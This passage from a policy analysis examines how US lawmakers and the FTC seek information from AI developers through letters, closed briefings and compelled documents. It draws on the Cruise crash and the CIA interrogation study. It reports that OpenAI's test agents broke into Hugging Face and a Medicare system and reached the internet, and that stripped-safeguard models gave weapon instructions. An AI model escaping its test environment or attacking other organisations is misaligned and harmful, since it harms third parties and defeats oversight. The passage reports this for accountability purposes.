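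The senators got a more useful answer when they asked whether OpenAI would let the government test its next major model before release. The company said it was working on an agreement with the US AI Safety Institute, a federal body that tested AI models, and the two signed one in August 2024. The letter probably didn't cause the agreement, since OpenAI was already negotiating with the institute, but it did get the company to make a public commitment that outsiders could check.

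### Hawley's inquiry

Hawley's letter to OpenAI of 9 September 2026 carried more authority than Casar's because Hawley chairs a subcommittee and belongs to the majority party. He asked 16 questions and requested a wide range of documents about the Hugging Face incident and OpenAI's internal policies (Solender and Curi, 2026, *Scoop*). *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach* (Kapko, 2026) reports that the request covered internal communications and the reasoning behind executives' decisions. These records are the most likely to show who let testing continue on 27 June, and why.

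Hawley also complained that OpenAI had "redacted many important details" in its August report. But his letter depended on the report, which supplied the evidence for his main charge, that the company had been reckless to continue testing after it saw its agents misbehave.

OpenAI first responded by pointing to the same report. Its spokesperson said that the company had carried out an extensive investigation and published a detailed account, according to ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026). OpenAI also gave this statement in response to Senator Chris Van Hollen, although he had asked the company to give federal cybersecurity agencies the information they would need to assess its models.

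OpenAI later agreed to answer lawmakers in writing, but no answers to Hawley's questions or second replies to Casar, who had set a deadline of 15 September, appear to have become public. The companies may have replied privately. In that case, the lawmakers and their staff may know much more than everyone else, but outside researchers cannot check the replies for mistakes.

Casar's office voluntarily put both August replies online, whereas written answers that follow a hearing normally become part of the published record. For example, Congress has published Anthropic's answers after a June 2025 House hearing (Anthropic, 2025), including one about its tests of R1, a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Anthropic also used those answers to recommend legislation, so they are lobbying as well as evidence.

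A false answer to Hawley would also be riskier than one to Casar, because the false-statements law might not cover a letter from minority members acting on their own. But neither letter required OpenAI to produce any documents.

### When a letter is enough

Lawmakers need little more than staff time to write a letter, and they can send it within days of an incident. Anthropic answered Casar in two weeks and OpenAI in three, so both replies arrived a month before the Washington hearing. The drawback is that a company can refuse the most important requests and suffer only some bad publicity. For OpenAI in August, refusing probably brought less bad publicity than disclosing the Medicare break-in would have.

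Letters work better when the company would lose little by complying. In 2026, Representative Josh Gottheimer objected to confidentiality agreements in Project Glasswing, an Anthropic programme for finding software vulnerabilities. The agreements had stopped participating organisations from sharing information about critical flaws. Anthropic then announced exceptions for urgent threats, and Representative Gottheimer's office credited his letter. That claim is plausible because the request was narrow and Anthropic had little to gain by refusing, although politicians tend to claim credit for such changes.

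Fifteen state attorneys general, led by Iowa's Brenna Bird, also made a request that OpenAI could easily meet. On 4 August, they told it to preserve all materials "relating in any way" to the July break-in at Hugging Face, as MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026) reports. In their letter (State attorneys general, 2026), they argued that OpenAI might have broken consumer-protection and data-privacy laws, which many of them enforce.

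OpenAI could comply with the letter without revealing anything, and ignoring it would have been dangerous. American courts can penalise a company that destroys relevant evidence when it has reason to expect a lawsuit, and after this letter OpenAI could hardly claim that it had no reason to expect one. The demand produced no information at the time, but it is probably more likely to help a future investigator than Casar's letter, which came six days later. The demand's weakness was that it focused on the July break-in. It seems to cover messages from May about the agents' message board, because the board played a part in the attack, but it might not cover records of the Medicare break-in in June.

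Attorneys general can also follow a letter with a subpoena. In December 2025, a coalition of 42 states wrote to OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic, Google and xAI, urging them to protect vulnerable users of their chatbots. Six months later, the same coalition subpoenaed OpenAI, according to eWeek's *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing*.

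## Closed briefings

On 31 July 2026, ten days before House Democrats sent OpenAI their 23 questions, Republican Andy Ogles and Democrat Delia Ramirez, who lead the House Homeland Security Committee's cybersecurity subcommittee, asked the company for a briefing. Their letter told Sam Altman that OpenAI had "seemingly failed to detect and disrupt" its agents' activity in real time (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). It had no list of questions, asked for no documents and set no deadline. The announcement on 3 August, *Ogles and Ramirez Request Briefing from OpenAI Following Serious AI Security Incident* (House Homeland Security Committee Democrats, 2026), added only that the two members wanted the briefing as soon as possible.

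Neither the committee nor OpenAI appears to have said publicly whether the briefing took place. A week after the announcement, Ramirez joined Casar in asking the Speaker for open hearings with AI chief executives (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, *Casar Leads Call For Congressional Hearings With AI CEOs*, 2026). OpenAI may have turned her down, she may have found the briefing inadequate, or she may have wanted both a briefing and hearings from the start.

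Little more is known about OpenAI's other private contacts that summer. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Sam Altman and Jensen Huang to meet Senate Intelligence's top Democrat* that Altman was due to meet Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, in the last week of July. A news report reposted by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu cites a White House official as saying that Michael Kratsios, the president's technology adviser, had been briefed on OpenAI's disclosure, but does not identify who briefed him. House Democrats asked OpenAI whether it had shared information about the break-in with any government agency, and Casar complained that its reply named none.

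### How a briefing works

Officials often ask for a briefing after an incident, but companies also offer briefings when they want officials to know something. In April 2026, OpenAI said it had briefed several House and Senate committees in one week, as well as the White House, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models*. Andrew Garbarino, the Republican chair of the House Homeland Security Committee, had also been hosting private roundtables with technology executives.

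A company normally chooses who speaks for it at a closed briefing. On 13 May, Anthropic gave Garbarino's committee a closed briefing on Mythos, a model it had held back from full public release because of its hacking abilities. CyberScoop's *Closed briefing sets stage for House hearing on Anthropic's Mythos* reports that the speakers were Logan Graham, from the team that tests Anthropic's models for dangerous abilities, and Josh Tilstra, from its national security policy team.

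Ogles, Ramirez and the committee's senior Democrat, Bennie Thompson, missed the briefing, though they were among the members with the most use for it. Ramirez's staff planned to summarise it for her. If she had missed a hearing, she could have read the transcript. An aide's summary tends to lose the exact words and qualifications, which matter most if someone later asks whether the company misled the committee.

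Anthropic gave a live demonstration of Mythos finding software flaws. A demonstration is good evidence that a model can do something, and it can persuade people who would never read a test report. But it shows very little about what the model has done elsewhere. Anthropic had not yet noticed its own break-ins of January and April, so even candid speakers could not have told the committee about them.

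Briefings usually leave no transcript, only whatever notes people took. The public record of the May session consists mainly of two anonymous accounts. A committee aide said the session had reinforced the urgency of getting advanced American models to federal agencies, and a second person called it "productive". Government Executive's *House Homeland panel gets a rare look at advanced AI tool* (2026) reports that members asked whether Anthropic's legal dispute with the Defense Department, which had labelled the company a supply chain risk, was affecting other agencies' use of its models. Neither account includes Anthropic's answer. The company wanted the government as a customer, so it had an obvious reason to show Mythos at its most useful.

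### Private and classified briefings

After a private, unclassified briefing, officials may repeat anything they have not promised to keep confidential. They are restrained mainly by the risk that the company will tell them less next time. A classified briefing takes place in a secure room, congressional staff need security clearances to attend, and repeating what they hear can be a crime.

American rules let the government classify only information that it owns, produces or controls. A company's own test results therefore do not become classified just because an executive describes them in a secure room. But an official who is unsure which parts of a briefing are classified will probably repeat none of it. Officials should ask at the end which statements were classified, and get the rest in a form they can share with outside experts.

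OpenAI and Anthropic each gave the committee's staff a classified briefing on the same Thursday in April. The subjects included their new hacking-capable models, the risks to critical infrastructure, and a memo in which the White House accused China of copying American models on an industrial scale. An aide described the briefings to Axios as "proactive engagement", and the companies' own comments were just as general. People who did not attend cannot tell how accurate or complete the briefings were. The staff could judge this better, because they met the companies separately and could ask both the same question.

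Members said much more publicly about a different closed session that week, where they saw AI models whose safeguards had been bypassed. Representative August Pfluger called what he saw "very scary". An article on the House Homeland Security Committee's website reports that the session focused on how terrorists could use such tools, for example to bomb the Capitol. The public learned more from this session than from either company's briefing, but politicians' alarm is weak evidence of how much the models would help an attacker.

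### The Senate's closed forums in 2023

The Senate had tried private meetings with AI companies on a much larger scale in 2023. Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, organised nine closed "AI Insight Forums" between September and December. The first brought Altman, Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and other technology executives together with union and civil rights leaders. More than 60 senators attended, but they could not question the speakers directly. Hawley stayed away and objected to letting the largest technology companies advise Congress behind closed doors.

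Schumer said afterwards that when he asked the guests whether government should play a role in regulating AI, all of them raised their hands. Their answers gave almost no useful information, since agreeing committed nobody to any particular rule.

A disagreement between two attendees was more useful. The Washington Post reported that Tristan Harris, who runs the Center for Humane Technology, said his group had spent about $800 removing the safeguards from Meta's Llama 2 model, which then gave instructions for making a biological weapon. Zuckerberg replied that people could already find such information online. Meta was unlikely to raise the subject itself, so it helped the senators to have a critic present who had tested the model. But they could not determine whether the instructions would have worked.

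The forums were meant to educate senators before they wrote laws, so judging them as investigations would be unfair. But they achieved little even as preparation for lawmaking. The working group that organized them published its recommendations in 2024, and ABC News reports that Congress has done little to follow up.

### Does privacy bring candour?

The usual argument for closed briefings is that people speak more honestly in private. The best evidence comes from the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets interest rates at the US Federal Reserve. Staff taped its meetings to help them write the minutes, and members believed the tapes were later erased. In October 1993, the chair, Alan Greenspan, told Congress that the Fed had kept transcripts going back to 1976. The Fed soon agreed to publish them after a five-year delay. Researchers can compare what members said when they expected privacy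 with what they said after they knew the transcripts would be published.

*Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent* (2008), by Ellen Meade and David Stasavage, makes this comparison by using the transcripts to record whether each member voiced disagreement with Greenspan's proposal on interest rates. Members became less likely to voice disagreement after they learned that the transcripts would become public. This supports the claim that people are more candid in private, at least about disagreeing with a superior.

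Stephen Hansen, Michael McMahon and Andrea Prat found a more mixed result in *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC* (2018). They used software to analyse what members talked about in the 149 meetings that Greenspan chaired between 1987 and 2006. They compared newer members with long-serving ones, because simply comparing the years before and after 1993 could mislead. Other things changed at about the same time. In February 1994, for example, the Fed began announcing its rate decisions immediately. Most such changes would have affected everyone, but publicity should have affected newer members more because they were still making their reputations.

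After 1993, newer members came to the discussion of the economy better prepared. Relative to their experienced colleagues, they covered more topics and cited more figures than before. When the committee discussed what to do about interest rates, they spoke less often and sounded more like Greenspan. The researchers also measured whose topics other members later took up, and found that newer members had become more influential. They concluded that the gain from better preparation probably outweighed the loss from conformity.

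The central bankers on the committee had a common task and worked from the same staff forecasts, so publicity mostly discouraged them from voicing doubts and half-formed opinions. A company briefing its overseer, by contrast, has facts that the officials lack, and sometimes a strong reason to keep those facts from these officials in particular. Excluding journalists does not remove that reason, because the officials who could punish the company still hear what it says.

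Privacy can even make concealment more attractive. In the earlier example with invented numbers, admitting a break-in cost a developer $50 million, while concealing it had a 10% chance of discovery and an expected cost of $20.05 million. Suppose a private briefing reduces the cost of admission to $15 million because customers will not hear about it. Admission is then cheaper. But if the briefing leaves no notes, the chance of discovery may fall too. At 5%, the expected cost of concealment is only about $10 million, which is again less than the cost of admission.

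The comparison with the Fed works best for questions of judgement, such as how much a company's monitoring misses. Even then, an engineer's manager is often in the briefing, and the engineer may worry more about the manager's reaction than the public's. Officials who want the engineer's own view need to speak to the engineer without the manager there.

Keeping notes of a closed briefing may not make a company much less candid. Before 1993, members of the Fed's committee spoke freely with a tape running because they thought no outsider would hear it. A company would be warier of a regulator's notes than those members were of a colleague's tape. But the Fed studies measured the effect of expecting publication, so they are not evidence against keeping a confidential record.

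### How Cruise briefed its regulators

On 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her too and stopped. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

Cruise staff met several groups of officials the next day, including the federal road-safety regulator (NHTSA) and California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV). Cruise later hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to find out what had gone wrong in those meetings. The firm interviewed 88 people, reviewed more than 200,000 documents and published its report in January 2024. The report found that more than 100 Cruise employees had known about the dragging before the meetings, but the staff who attended did not point it out to the regulators. They had planned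 to play the full video and let officials see for themselves. At several meetings, a poor internet connection seems to have interrupted the video or made it hard to follow, and the staff still didn't mention the dragging.

Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership, bad judgement and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, and did not find that Cruise had set out to deceive anyone. It described executives preoccupied with correcting news reports that the Cruise car had caused the accident. Cruise was paying the firm, which is a reason for caution, but the report criticized the company. In one way its account is more worrying than a plot, because it means a company can leave regulators ignorant of the most important fact without anyone deciding to lie.

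Cruise said it had played the whole video for DMV officials at the 3 October meeting, but the DMV said the version it saw ended when the car first stopped. The DMV learned about the dragging from another agency and received the full recording ten days after the meeting. If Cruise had left a copy with the officials, this dispute would not have arisen.

Cruise paid California's utilities regulator $112,500 for withholding information about the crash. The larger fines were for written reports to NHTSA that had also left out the dragging. Cruise paid NHTSA $1.5 million and another $500,000 under an agreement with federal prosecutors, in which it admitted submitting a false report to influence an investigation. It is much easier to prove what a written report left out than what someone failed to say in a briefing.

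The DMV's response hurt Cruise far more than the fines did. On 24 October, the agency suspended the company's permits to run driverless cars, partly because it concluded that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Cruise stopped its driverless service across the country two days later, and its chief executive resigned in November. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business at the end of 2024, though it gave cost and competition as its reasons. American AI developers do not operate under a comparable permit that a regulator could suspend.

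### What the CIA told senators in private

The Senate Intelligence Committee is a good test of whether secrecy is enough to produce honest answers, because it meets in secure rooms and its members and staff can receive highly classified information. In 2009 the committee began a study of the CIA's detention and interrogation of terrorism suspects after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Its staff spent years reviewing more than six million pages of CIA records, and the committee published a summary of the study in December 2014.

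The study compared the CIA's statements to officials with its internal records. An appendix does this in detail for one closed session, on 12 April 2007, at which the agency's director, Michael Hayden, testified. Hayden said the most serious injury he knew of was bruising from shackles, but the records described worse injuries as well as psychological harm. When asked whether any detainee had died, he said only one man had, before the programme began. That man, Gul Rahman, died in a CIA prison in Afghanistan in November 2002. The CIA had by then been holding and harshly interrogating detainees for months, so Hayden's answer was correct only under a very narrow definition of the programme. The agency also repeatedly said it had held fewer than 100 people, but the study counted at least 119.

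The CIA conceded some errors but denied that it had systematically misled Congress, and most of the committee's Republicans rejected the study's main conclusions. They objected that the study's staff had not interviewed the CIA officers involved. This is a fair criticism, because the records can show that a statement was wrong, but it is harder to tell from them whether the speaker knew it was wrong.

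The committee could make this comparison only because a transcript of Hayden's session existed. Earlier briefings for a few senior members had left much thinner records. In 2009, Bob Graham, who had chaired the committee in 2002, asked the CIA when it had briefed him about interrogations, and the agency gave him four dates. Graham, who was known for recording his daily activities in small notebooks, checked them and found that no briefing had taken place on three of those dates. The CIA accepted that he was right. Few officials keep such notes, and without them Graham would have had only his memory to set against the agency's list.

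### What briefings do well, and how to check them

Closed briefings suit technical details that would be harmful to publish, such as exactly how an agent escaped from a test and which software flaws nobody has fixed yet. OpenAI did not publish its logs when lawmakers asked, but it could have shown them to cleared staff.

Briefings are also a good way to give early warning. OpenAI and Anthropic briefed the House committee in April, while Anthropic was still withholding Mythos from the public. Garbarino told Axios that such meetings help ensure "Congress is asking the right questions". This is a sensible use of a briefing, provided that officials then ask those questions where the answers will be recorded. Garbarino's committee had already used a public forum for a related subject in November 2025, when it asked Anthropic to testify after the company reported that Chinese hackers had used its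 model (House Homeland Security Committee, *Homeland Republicans Request Anthropic, Google, Quantum Xchange Testimony*, 2025).

Officials can make a briefing much easier to check by asking for documents first. Garbarino did this on the day Ogles and Ramirez wrote to OpenAI. He and John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, wrote to DoorDash, a food delivery company that was using a Chinese AI model to review some of its code. The letter was part of an investigation into American companies' use of such models, which the House Homeland Security Committee describes in *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Continue Joint Investigation Into Security Risks* (2026). HaystackID, a company that helps businesses manage legal records, describes the letter's requests.

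| | Letter to OpenAI, 31 July | Letter to DoorDash, 31 July |
|---|---|---|
| Reason for writing | OpenAI's models had broken into another company | DoorDash was using a Chinese model |
| Documents | None | Seven categories of information and records, due by 14 August |
| Who should give the briefing | Not specified | Staff responsible for AI infrastructure, software security, model evaluation, procurement, and legal or compliance review |
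| When | No date in the letter | By 21 August |
| Preservation of records | Not mentioned | Required for paper and electronic records |

DoorDash faced far more searching demands than OpenAI, although nobody had accused it of breaking into anything. Its letter asked the company to explain why it had not run particular security tests. Committee staff would have had a week to read the documents before meeting the people who worked on the systems. But neither letter was a subpoena, and as of 17 August neither DoorDash nor the committees had said publicly whether the company had produced any documents. The DoorDash letter is therefore a good model of what to ask for, but it does not yet show that companies will comply.

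A second account from outside the company also helps. General Joshua Rudd, who leads the National Security Agency, briefed Warner and the Intelligence Committee's Republican chair, Tom Cotton, on Mythos. His agency reportedly had access to the model, so he may have been able to tell them things that Anthropic did not know or preferred not to emphasise. An agency that relies on a model has reasons to praise it, but less reason than the developer to hide the developer's mistakes.

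After the meeting, officials should send the company a written summary of what it told them and ask for corrections within a few days. If the DMV had written to Cruise on 4 October that the car "struck the pedestrian and stopped", Cruise would have had to correct the summary or leave a false written account uncorrected. The summary can stay confidential, and officials should keep it with copies of every slide, log and video the company showed them.

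Dated notes from a briefing become more valuable as other evidence comes out. If OpenAI briefed Ogles and Ramirez before it published its report in late August, their staff's notes would show whether the company told them that its agents had been reaching the internet since May.

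## Compelled documents

In August 2026 OpenAI declined to release its logs, and in September Sam Altman stayed away from a Senate hearing. Neither refusal broke any law. On 14 October the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands, which are harder to refuse because a company that ignores one can be brought before a federal judge. According to *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026), each demand was more than 50 pages long.

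Even under a legal order, the company searches its own files and its lawyers decide what the order covers, so how much officials learn depends on these routine steps.

### From the demand to the evidence

Officials first need authority over the subject. At the FTC, the commissioners pass a resolution authorising an investigation, and one of them signs each demand. A congressional committee can issue subpoenas only on subjects its chamber has assigned to it, and the inquiry must have some connection to lawmaking. Courts rarely refuse to enforce an agency's demand. Under the Supreme Court's test in *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), the agency must have authority for the inquiry, the demand must not be too indefinite, and the information must be reasonably relevant.

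Staff then draft the demand, and small differences in wording can leave out important documents. A demand for all messages "about the Hugging Face break-in" could miss most of what OpenAI's staff wrote on 27 June, because the break-in had not happened yet and they were discussing the ExploitGym alert. A safer demand names the test, the on-call teams and a range of dates, and defines "document" to include chat messages, drafts and agents' logs.

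Next, the two sides negotiate. FTC rules require the company's lawyers to meet agency staff within 14 days, and normally give the company 20 days to ask the commissioners to cancel or narrow the demand. Much of the bargaining is over custodians, the employees whose files the company will search. The company knows who was on call on 27 June and the officials don't, so they should get staff rosters and a list of internal systems before they agree on custodians. Delay usually helps the company, especially in the House, where subpoenas lapse at the end of each two-year Congress.

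Developers can also negotiate how many documents they hand over. When The New York Times and other publishers sued OpenAI for copyright infringement, they wanted 120 million ChatGPT conversations, and OpenAI offered a sample of 20 million. OpenAI later objected to handing over the full sample, arguing that almost all of it was irrelevant and that users expected privacy. In November 2025 a magistrate judge ordered it to produce all 20 million, with identifying details removed.

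An honest company can miss much of the relevant evidence when it searches its own documents. In *An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System* (1985), David Blair and M. E. Maron tested searches of about 40,000 documents from a large lawsuit. The lawyers kept searching until they believed they had at least 75% of the relevant documents, but on average they had found about 20%. The searches missed documents because people had described the same things in different words. Some of those involved in an accident, for example, had called it an "incident" or a "difficulty". Search software is much better now, but a search for "message board" would still miss messages OpenAI's staff wrote in June if they used other words for it.

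Officials can check a search without repeating it by sampling the files the company rejected. Suppose a company collects a million files, marks 20,000 as relevant and rejects the other 980,000. An independent reader checks 1,000 randomly chosen rejected files and finds that 10 are relevant. The rejected files then probably include about 9,800 relevant ones, so the search found about 67% of the relevant files (20,000 of 29,800). Because the sample contained only 10 relevant files, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 50% to 80%, but this estimate is still far better evidence than the company's own assurance. The check cannot detect files that the company never collected, such as messages on employees' own phones.

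The company's lawyers also remove privileged documents, mainly confidential exchanges about legal advice, and list them in a log. Privilege protects the exchange but not the underlying facts, so an engineer who told a lawyer about an alert can still be questioned about the alert. Companies sometimes claim privilege over documents it doesn't cover. After a hacker stole data on about 100 million Capital One customers in 2019, some customers sued, and the bank refused to give them a report by the security firm Mandiant, saying it was prepared for the bank's lawyers. A judge ordered the bank to hand it over because the bank would have commissioned a similar report for business reasons anyway. Officials could make the same argument about the technical experts OpenAI retained to assist its outside counsel. Congressional committees maintain that they need not honour attorney-client privilege at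 all, though they often do.

The remaining files usually arrive in batches over several months. Officials should insist on the original electronic versions, which record when someone sent a message, who received it and sometimes whether anyone edited it. An uncooperative company can bury a few damaging messages among hundreds of thousands of harmless ones. If a company withholds documents, the FTC cannot punish it directly and has to ask a federal court to order compliance. A company that defies the court risks heavy fines for contempt.

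### Records made at the time

Compelling documents is worth the effort because messages written at the time are usually better evidence than answers given later. In *United States v. United States Gypsum* (1948), the Supreme Court gave little weight to witnesses whose testimony conflicted with documents from the time. In *Gestmin v Credit Suisse* (2013), the English judge George Leggatt wrote that people trust their memories too much, and that preparing for a case makes the problem worse because witnesses reread their statements and the papers until they remember those instead of the events. He advised relying mainly on documents and known facts.

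OpenAI can now write a careful and honest explanation of why the ExploitGym test continued, but the people writing it would know the outcome, which staff did not know when they exchanged messages on 27 June.

People can still misread old messages. In 2016 Mark Forkner, a Boeing pilot, told a colleague that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)" about software that investigators later linked to two fatal crashes of the 737 MAX. The message looked like a confession when it became public in 2019. His lawyers said he had been talking about a malfunctioning simulator, and in 2022 a jury acquitted him of fraud.

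Jokes in internal messages can also mislead. In a copyright suit against Meta, authors obtained a message in which an engineer wrote that "torrenting from a corporate laptop doesn't feel right", followed by a smiling emoji. He was talking about downloading pirated books to train AI models. The press liked the message, but it doesn't show who made the decision. An internal memo was much stronger evidence, because it recorded that the question had gone up to "MZ", presumably Mark Zuckerberg, and that the AI team had then received approval. Drafts need similar care, since a company may have rejected one for good reasons.

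A warning from one worried employee is the hardest kind of record to interpret. In a large company, somebody has usually warned about almost everything, so an investigator who looks for warnings about a particular failure will probably find one. If staff raised 200 concerns in a month and only one proved correct, the managers who missed it look less reckless than they would if it had been the only concern raised. Officials should ask for every warning of the same kind from the same period, along with what managers did about each.

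### The House antitrust inquiry

The House Judiciary Committee's antitrust subcommittee ran probably the best-known recent document inquiry into technology companies. It began investigating Amazon, Apple, Facebook and Google in June 2019, collected 1,287,997 documents, and published a report of about 450 pages in October 2020. Spending one minute on each document would take ten people more than a year of full-time work.

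The subcommittee's requests were letters signed by leaders of both parties and backed by a possible subpoena. They named executives and subjects, such as Facebook's purchase of Instagram, and also asked for material that the companies had already given to antitrust agencies. The companies had already found and copied those files, so they could hardly call them too burdensome to produce. A committee could similarly ask OpenAI for whatever it gives the FTC.

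The number of documents a company supplied was a poor guide to their usefulness. Google supplied more than 1.1 million of the documents and Apple little more than 2,000, yet one of the most useful was an Apple email. Members already had the best records when they questioned the four chief executives on 29 July 2020.

| Company | What its chief executive told the hearing | What the records contained | What the company could say in reply |
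|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | US regulators had reviewed the Instagram purchase in 2012 and let it go ahead | A 2012 exchange in which Zuckerberg agreed that neutralising a potential competitor was one of his reasons | He wrote again within the hour to say he had not meant buying Instagram to stop it competing |
| Apple | It treated every developer the same | A 2016 email giving Amazon's video app a 15% commission, when the usual rate in a subscriber's first year was 30% | Other video services could get the same terms if they qualified |
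| Amazon | Jeff Bezos could not recall details from so long ago | Emails in which executives planned to match Diapers.com's prices whatever it cost | Matching a rival's prices is usually legal |

The Amazon emails supplied details that Bezos could not remember, and the Apple email suggested that Tim Cook's answer was too simple. The Facebook exchange is harder to interpret, because Zuckerberg may have been correcting a clumsy phrase or may have realised how it would look to a regulator. The FTC later used his emails in a lawsuit to break up the company, now called Meta. They were good evidence of what he was thinking in 2012, but the FTC lost in November 2025 because it had not shown that Meta still held a monopoly.

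### Lawsuits against AI companies

No legislature has published a comparable set of records from a frontier developer. The most revealing material about OpenAI's leadership came from a private lawsuit. Elon Musk, one of its founders, sued in 2024, claiming that Altman and others had betrayed the company's charitable mission. Through discovery, his lawyers obtained OpenAI's internal messages and sworn depositions from its former leaders. The trial opened in Oakland in April 2026.

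The most important evidence about safety came from Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer. According to Futurism's *Under Oath*, she testified that Altman had once wrongly told her the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip review by an internal safety board. Five senators had written to OpenAI about its safety practices in 2024 and learned nothing like this. The Wall Street Journal had published a similar account in March 2025, but now a named witness had given it under penalty of perjury.

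Murati runs a rival AI company, which gives her a reason to criticise OpenAI. But Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026) reports that she had wanted Altman to stay as chief executive in 2023 and feared that the company would fall apart without him. That makes it less likely that she was simply acting on a grudge. The same report quotes Shivon Zilis, a former board member, as saying the board "voiced extreme concern" that OpenAI had released ChatGPT without telling it properly. Zilis works for one of Musk's companies and has four children with him, so her word alone would be weak evidence. But Helen Toner, another former director, had already said publicly in 2024 that the board learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter.

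Other witnesses spoke more generally. Tasha McCauley, also a former director, described reports of a "toxic culture" in which people copied Altman's dishonesty, and said directors had doubted whether the board was really overseeing the business, according to Piedmont Exedra. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, had worried about Altman's leadership for about a year before the board removed Altman in November 2023, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. Sutskever sent the directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a pattern of lying. In his deposition, he said much of the material came from Murati and conceded that he had relied on second-hand knowledge. An investigator with only the memo might have counted Sutskever and Murati as two independent witnesses.

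The most famous record from the trial is much less informative to officials because it contains almost nothing about the safety of a model. During his brief removal, Altman asked Murati by text whether things were going in a good or bad direction, and she replied, "Sam this is very bad." Fortune (2026) notes that the exchange inspired countless memes.

Bloomberg Government wrote that Murati had accused Musk of "creating chaos", while Khaleej Times reported that she had accused Altman. The Khaleej Times version fits the rest of her testimony far better, but officials who plan to use a statement like this should get the court transcript rather than rely on news reports.

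Altman said on the stand, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson" (Axios, *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial*, 2026). In closing arguments, Musk's lawyer said OpenAI's leaders had failed to prioritise safety, and OpenAI's lawyer replied that the case against them ignored the evidence and the law (Bloomberg Government, *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI*). On 18 May the jury found that Musk had sued too late, without settling that argument.

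Discovery worked here because a very rich opponent was willing to pay for it. Musk owned a competing AI company, and his lawyers looked for whatever would embarrass Altman, so a legislature could not safely treat the evidence they selected as a fair sample. But OpenAI's lawyers could cross-examine the witnesses and introduce their own records, an opportunity a company doesn't get when someone leaks its files. The process was also slow, and jurors did not hear about the events of 2023 until the spring of 2026. Most of what the parties exchange in a lawsuit stays confidential unless somebody files it or uses it at trial.

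The subject of a lawsuit also limits what it can reveal. Authors who sued Anthropic over copyright established that it had downloaded more than seven million pirated books, and the company agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion. The plaintiffs had no reason to ask about dangerous tests. Newer cases may come closer to that topic. *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that eight states sued OpenAI on the day the FTC sent its demands, alleging that the company had misled users about the safety of its chatbot.

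### The FTC and AI developers

The FTC has compelled information from AI companies several times, using investigative demands and "6(b) orders". The agency uses 6(b) orders, named after a section of its founding statute, to collect information for studies that it may publish.

| Date | Who received the orders | Subject | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | OpenAI | Privacy, data security and harm to people's reputations | Investigative demand |
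| January 2024 | Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI | Investments and partnerships | 6(b) |
| September 2025 | Seven chatbot companies | Effects on children and teenagers | 6(b) |
| October 2026 | OpenAI and Anthropic | Safety incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy | Investigative demand |

The 2023 demand shows how long this can take. The Washington Post made the demand public, as Akin Gump's *Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Opens Investigation into OpenAI* (2023) explains, and more than three years later the FTC does not appear to have announced any result. The FTC's inquiry into partnerships ended with a staff report after about a year. By contrast, the inquiry described in Axios' *OpenAI, Meta, Google, xAI face chatbot scrutiny from FTC* (2025) concerned what chatbot makers had done to protect young people, a subject on which the companies' safety records would be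 useful.

The current investigation began in the summer of 2026, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). The FTC is relying on a law against unfair or deceptive business practices, which does not mention AI or dangerous models. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to them. It is unfair if it causes them substantial harm that they cannot reasonably avoid and that the benefits do not outweigh.

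That law explains why the agency asked for marketing materials as well as incident records. Suppose a developer told customers in June that it closely monitored its agents, while its staff were writing to one another that nobody was watching them. Neither document would prove much alone, but together they could support a charge of deception. The FTC used the same approach with OpenAI in 2023. According to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, it asked for the company's statements about its products' abilities and risks, and for any research on what consumers understood.

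The theory fits the summer's incidents awkwardly because the agents harmed other organisations during internal tests, and most of OpenAI's customers were unaffected. A developer that made no promises about its tests might have acted recklessly without deceiving anyone. The FTC's lawyers can probably find enough public promises to justify asking for the records, but they may focus more on what the company told its customers than on why a dangerous test continued.

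OpenAI said it would "engage constructively" with the agency. Anthropic responded mostly through the filing for its planned stock market listing. *Anthropic IPO filing flags legal risks as Claude advisor offering expands* (Almazora, 2026) reports that the filing describes a demand for material on consumer protection, privacy, data protection, and product safety and security. Anthropic warned investors that the investigation could bring significant costs and force it to change the design of its models.

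Those listing documents are also compelled disclosures. US securities law lets investors sue a company over a materially false or misleading statement in them, even if nobody meant to mislead. Anthropic disclosed in its documents that it had delayed training its next base model for more than a month while it improved its protection against theft. Casar had not asked about the delay in the letter to the company. Almazora also describes four break-ins in the filing as previously undisclosed, but they appear to be the four that Anthropic had made public by September.

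On 26 October, the day the filing appeared, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. A spokesperson told Curi (2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*) that people at other AI companies had received similar demands, but did not name them. FTC testimony is private and under oath, and the agency's lawyers can spend hours on one subject with the documents in front of them. If the lawyers read the documents first, an executive will find it much harder to give the kind of vague answer that gets through a five-minute round of questions in Congress.

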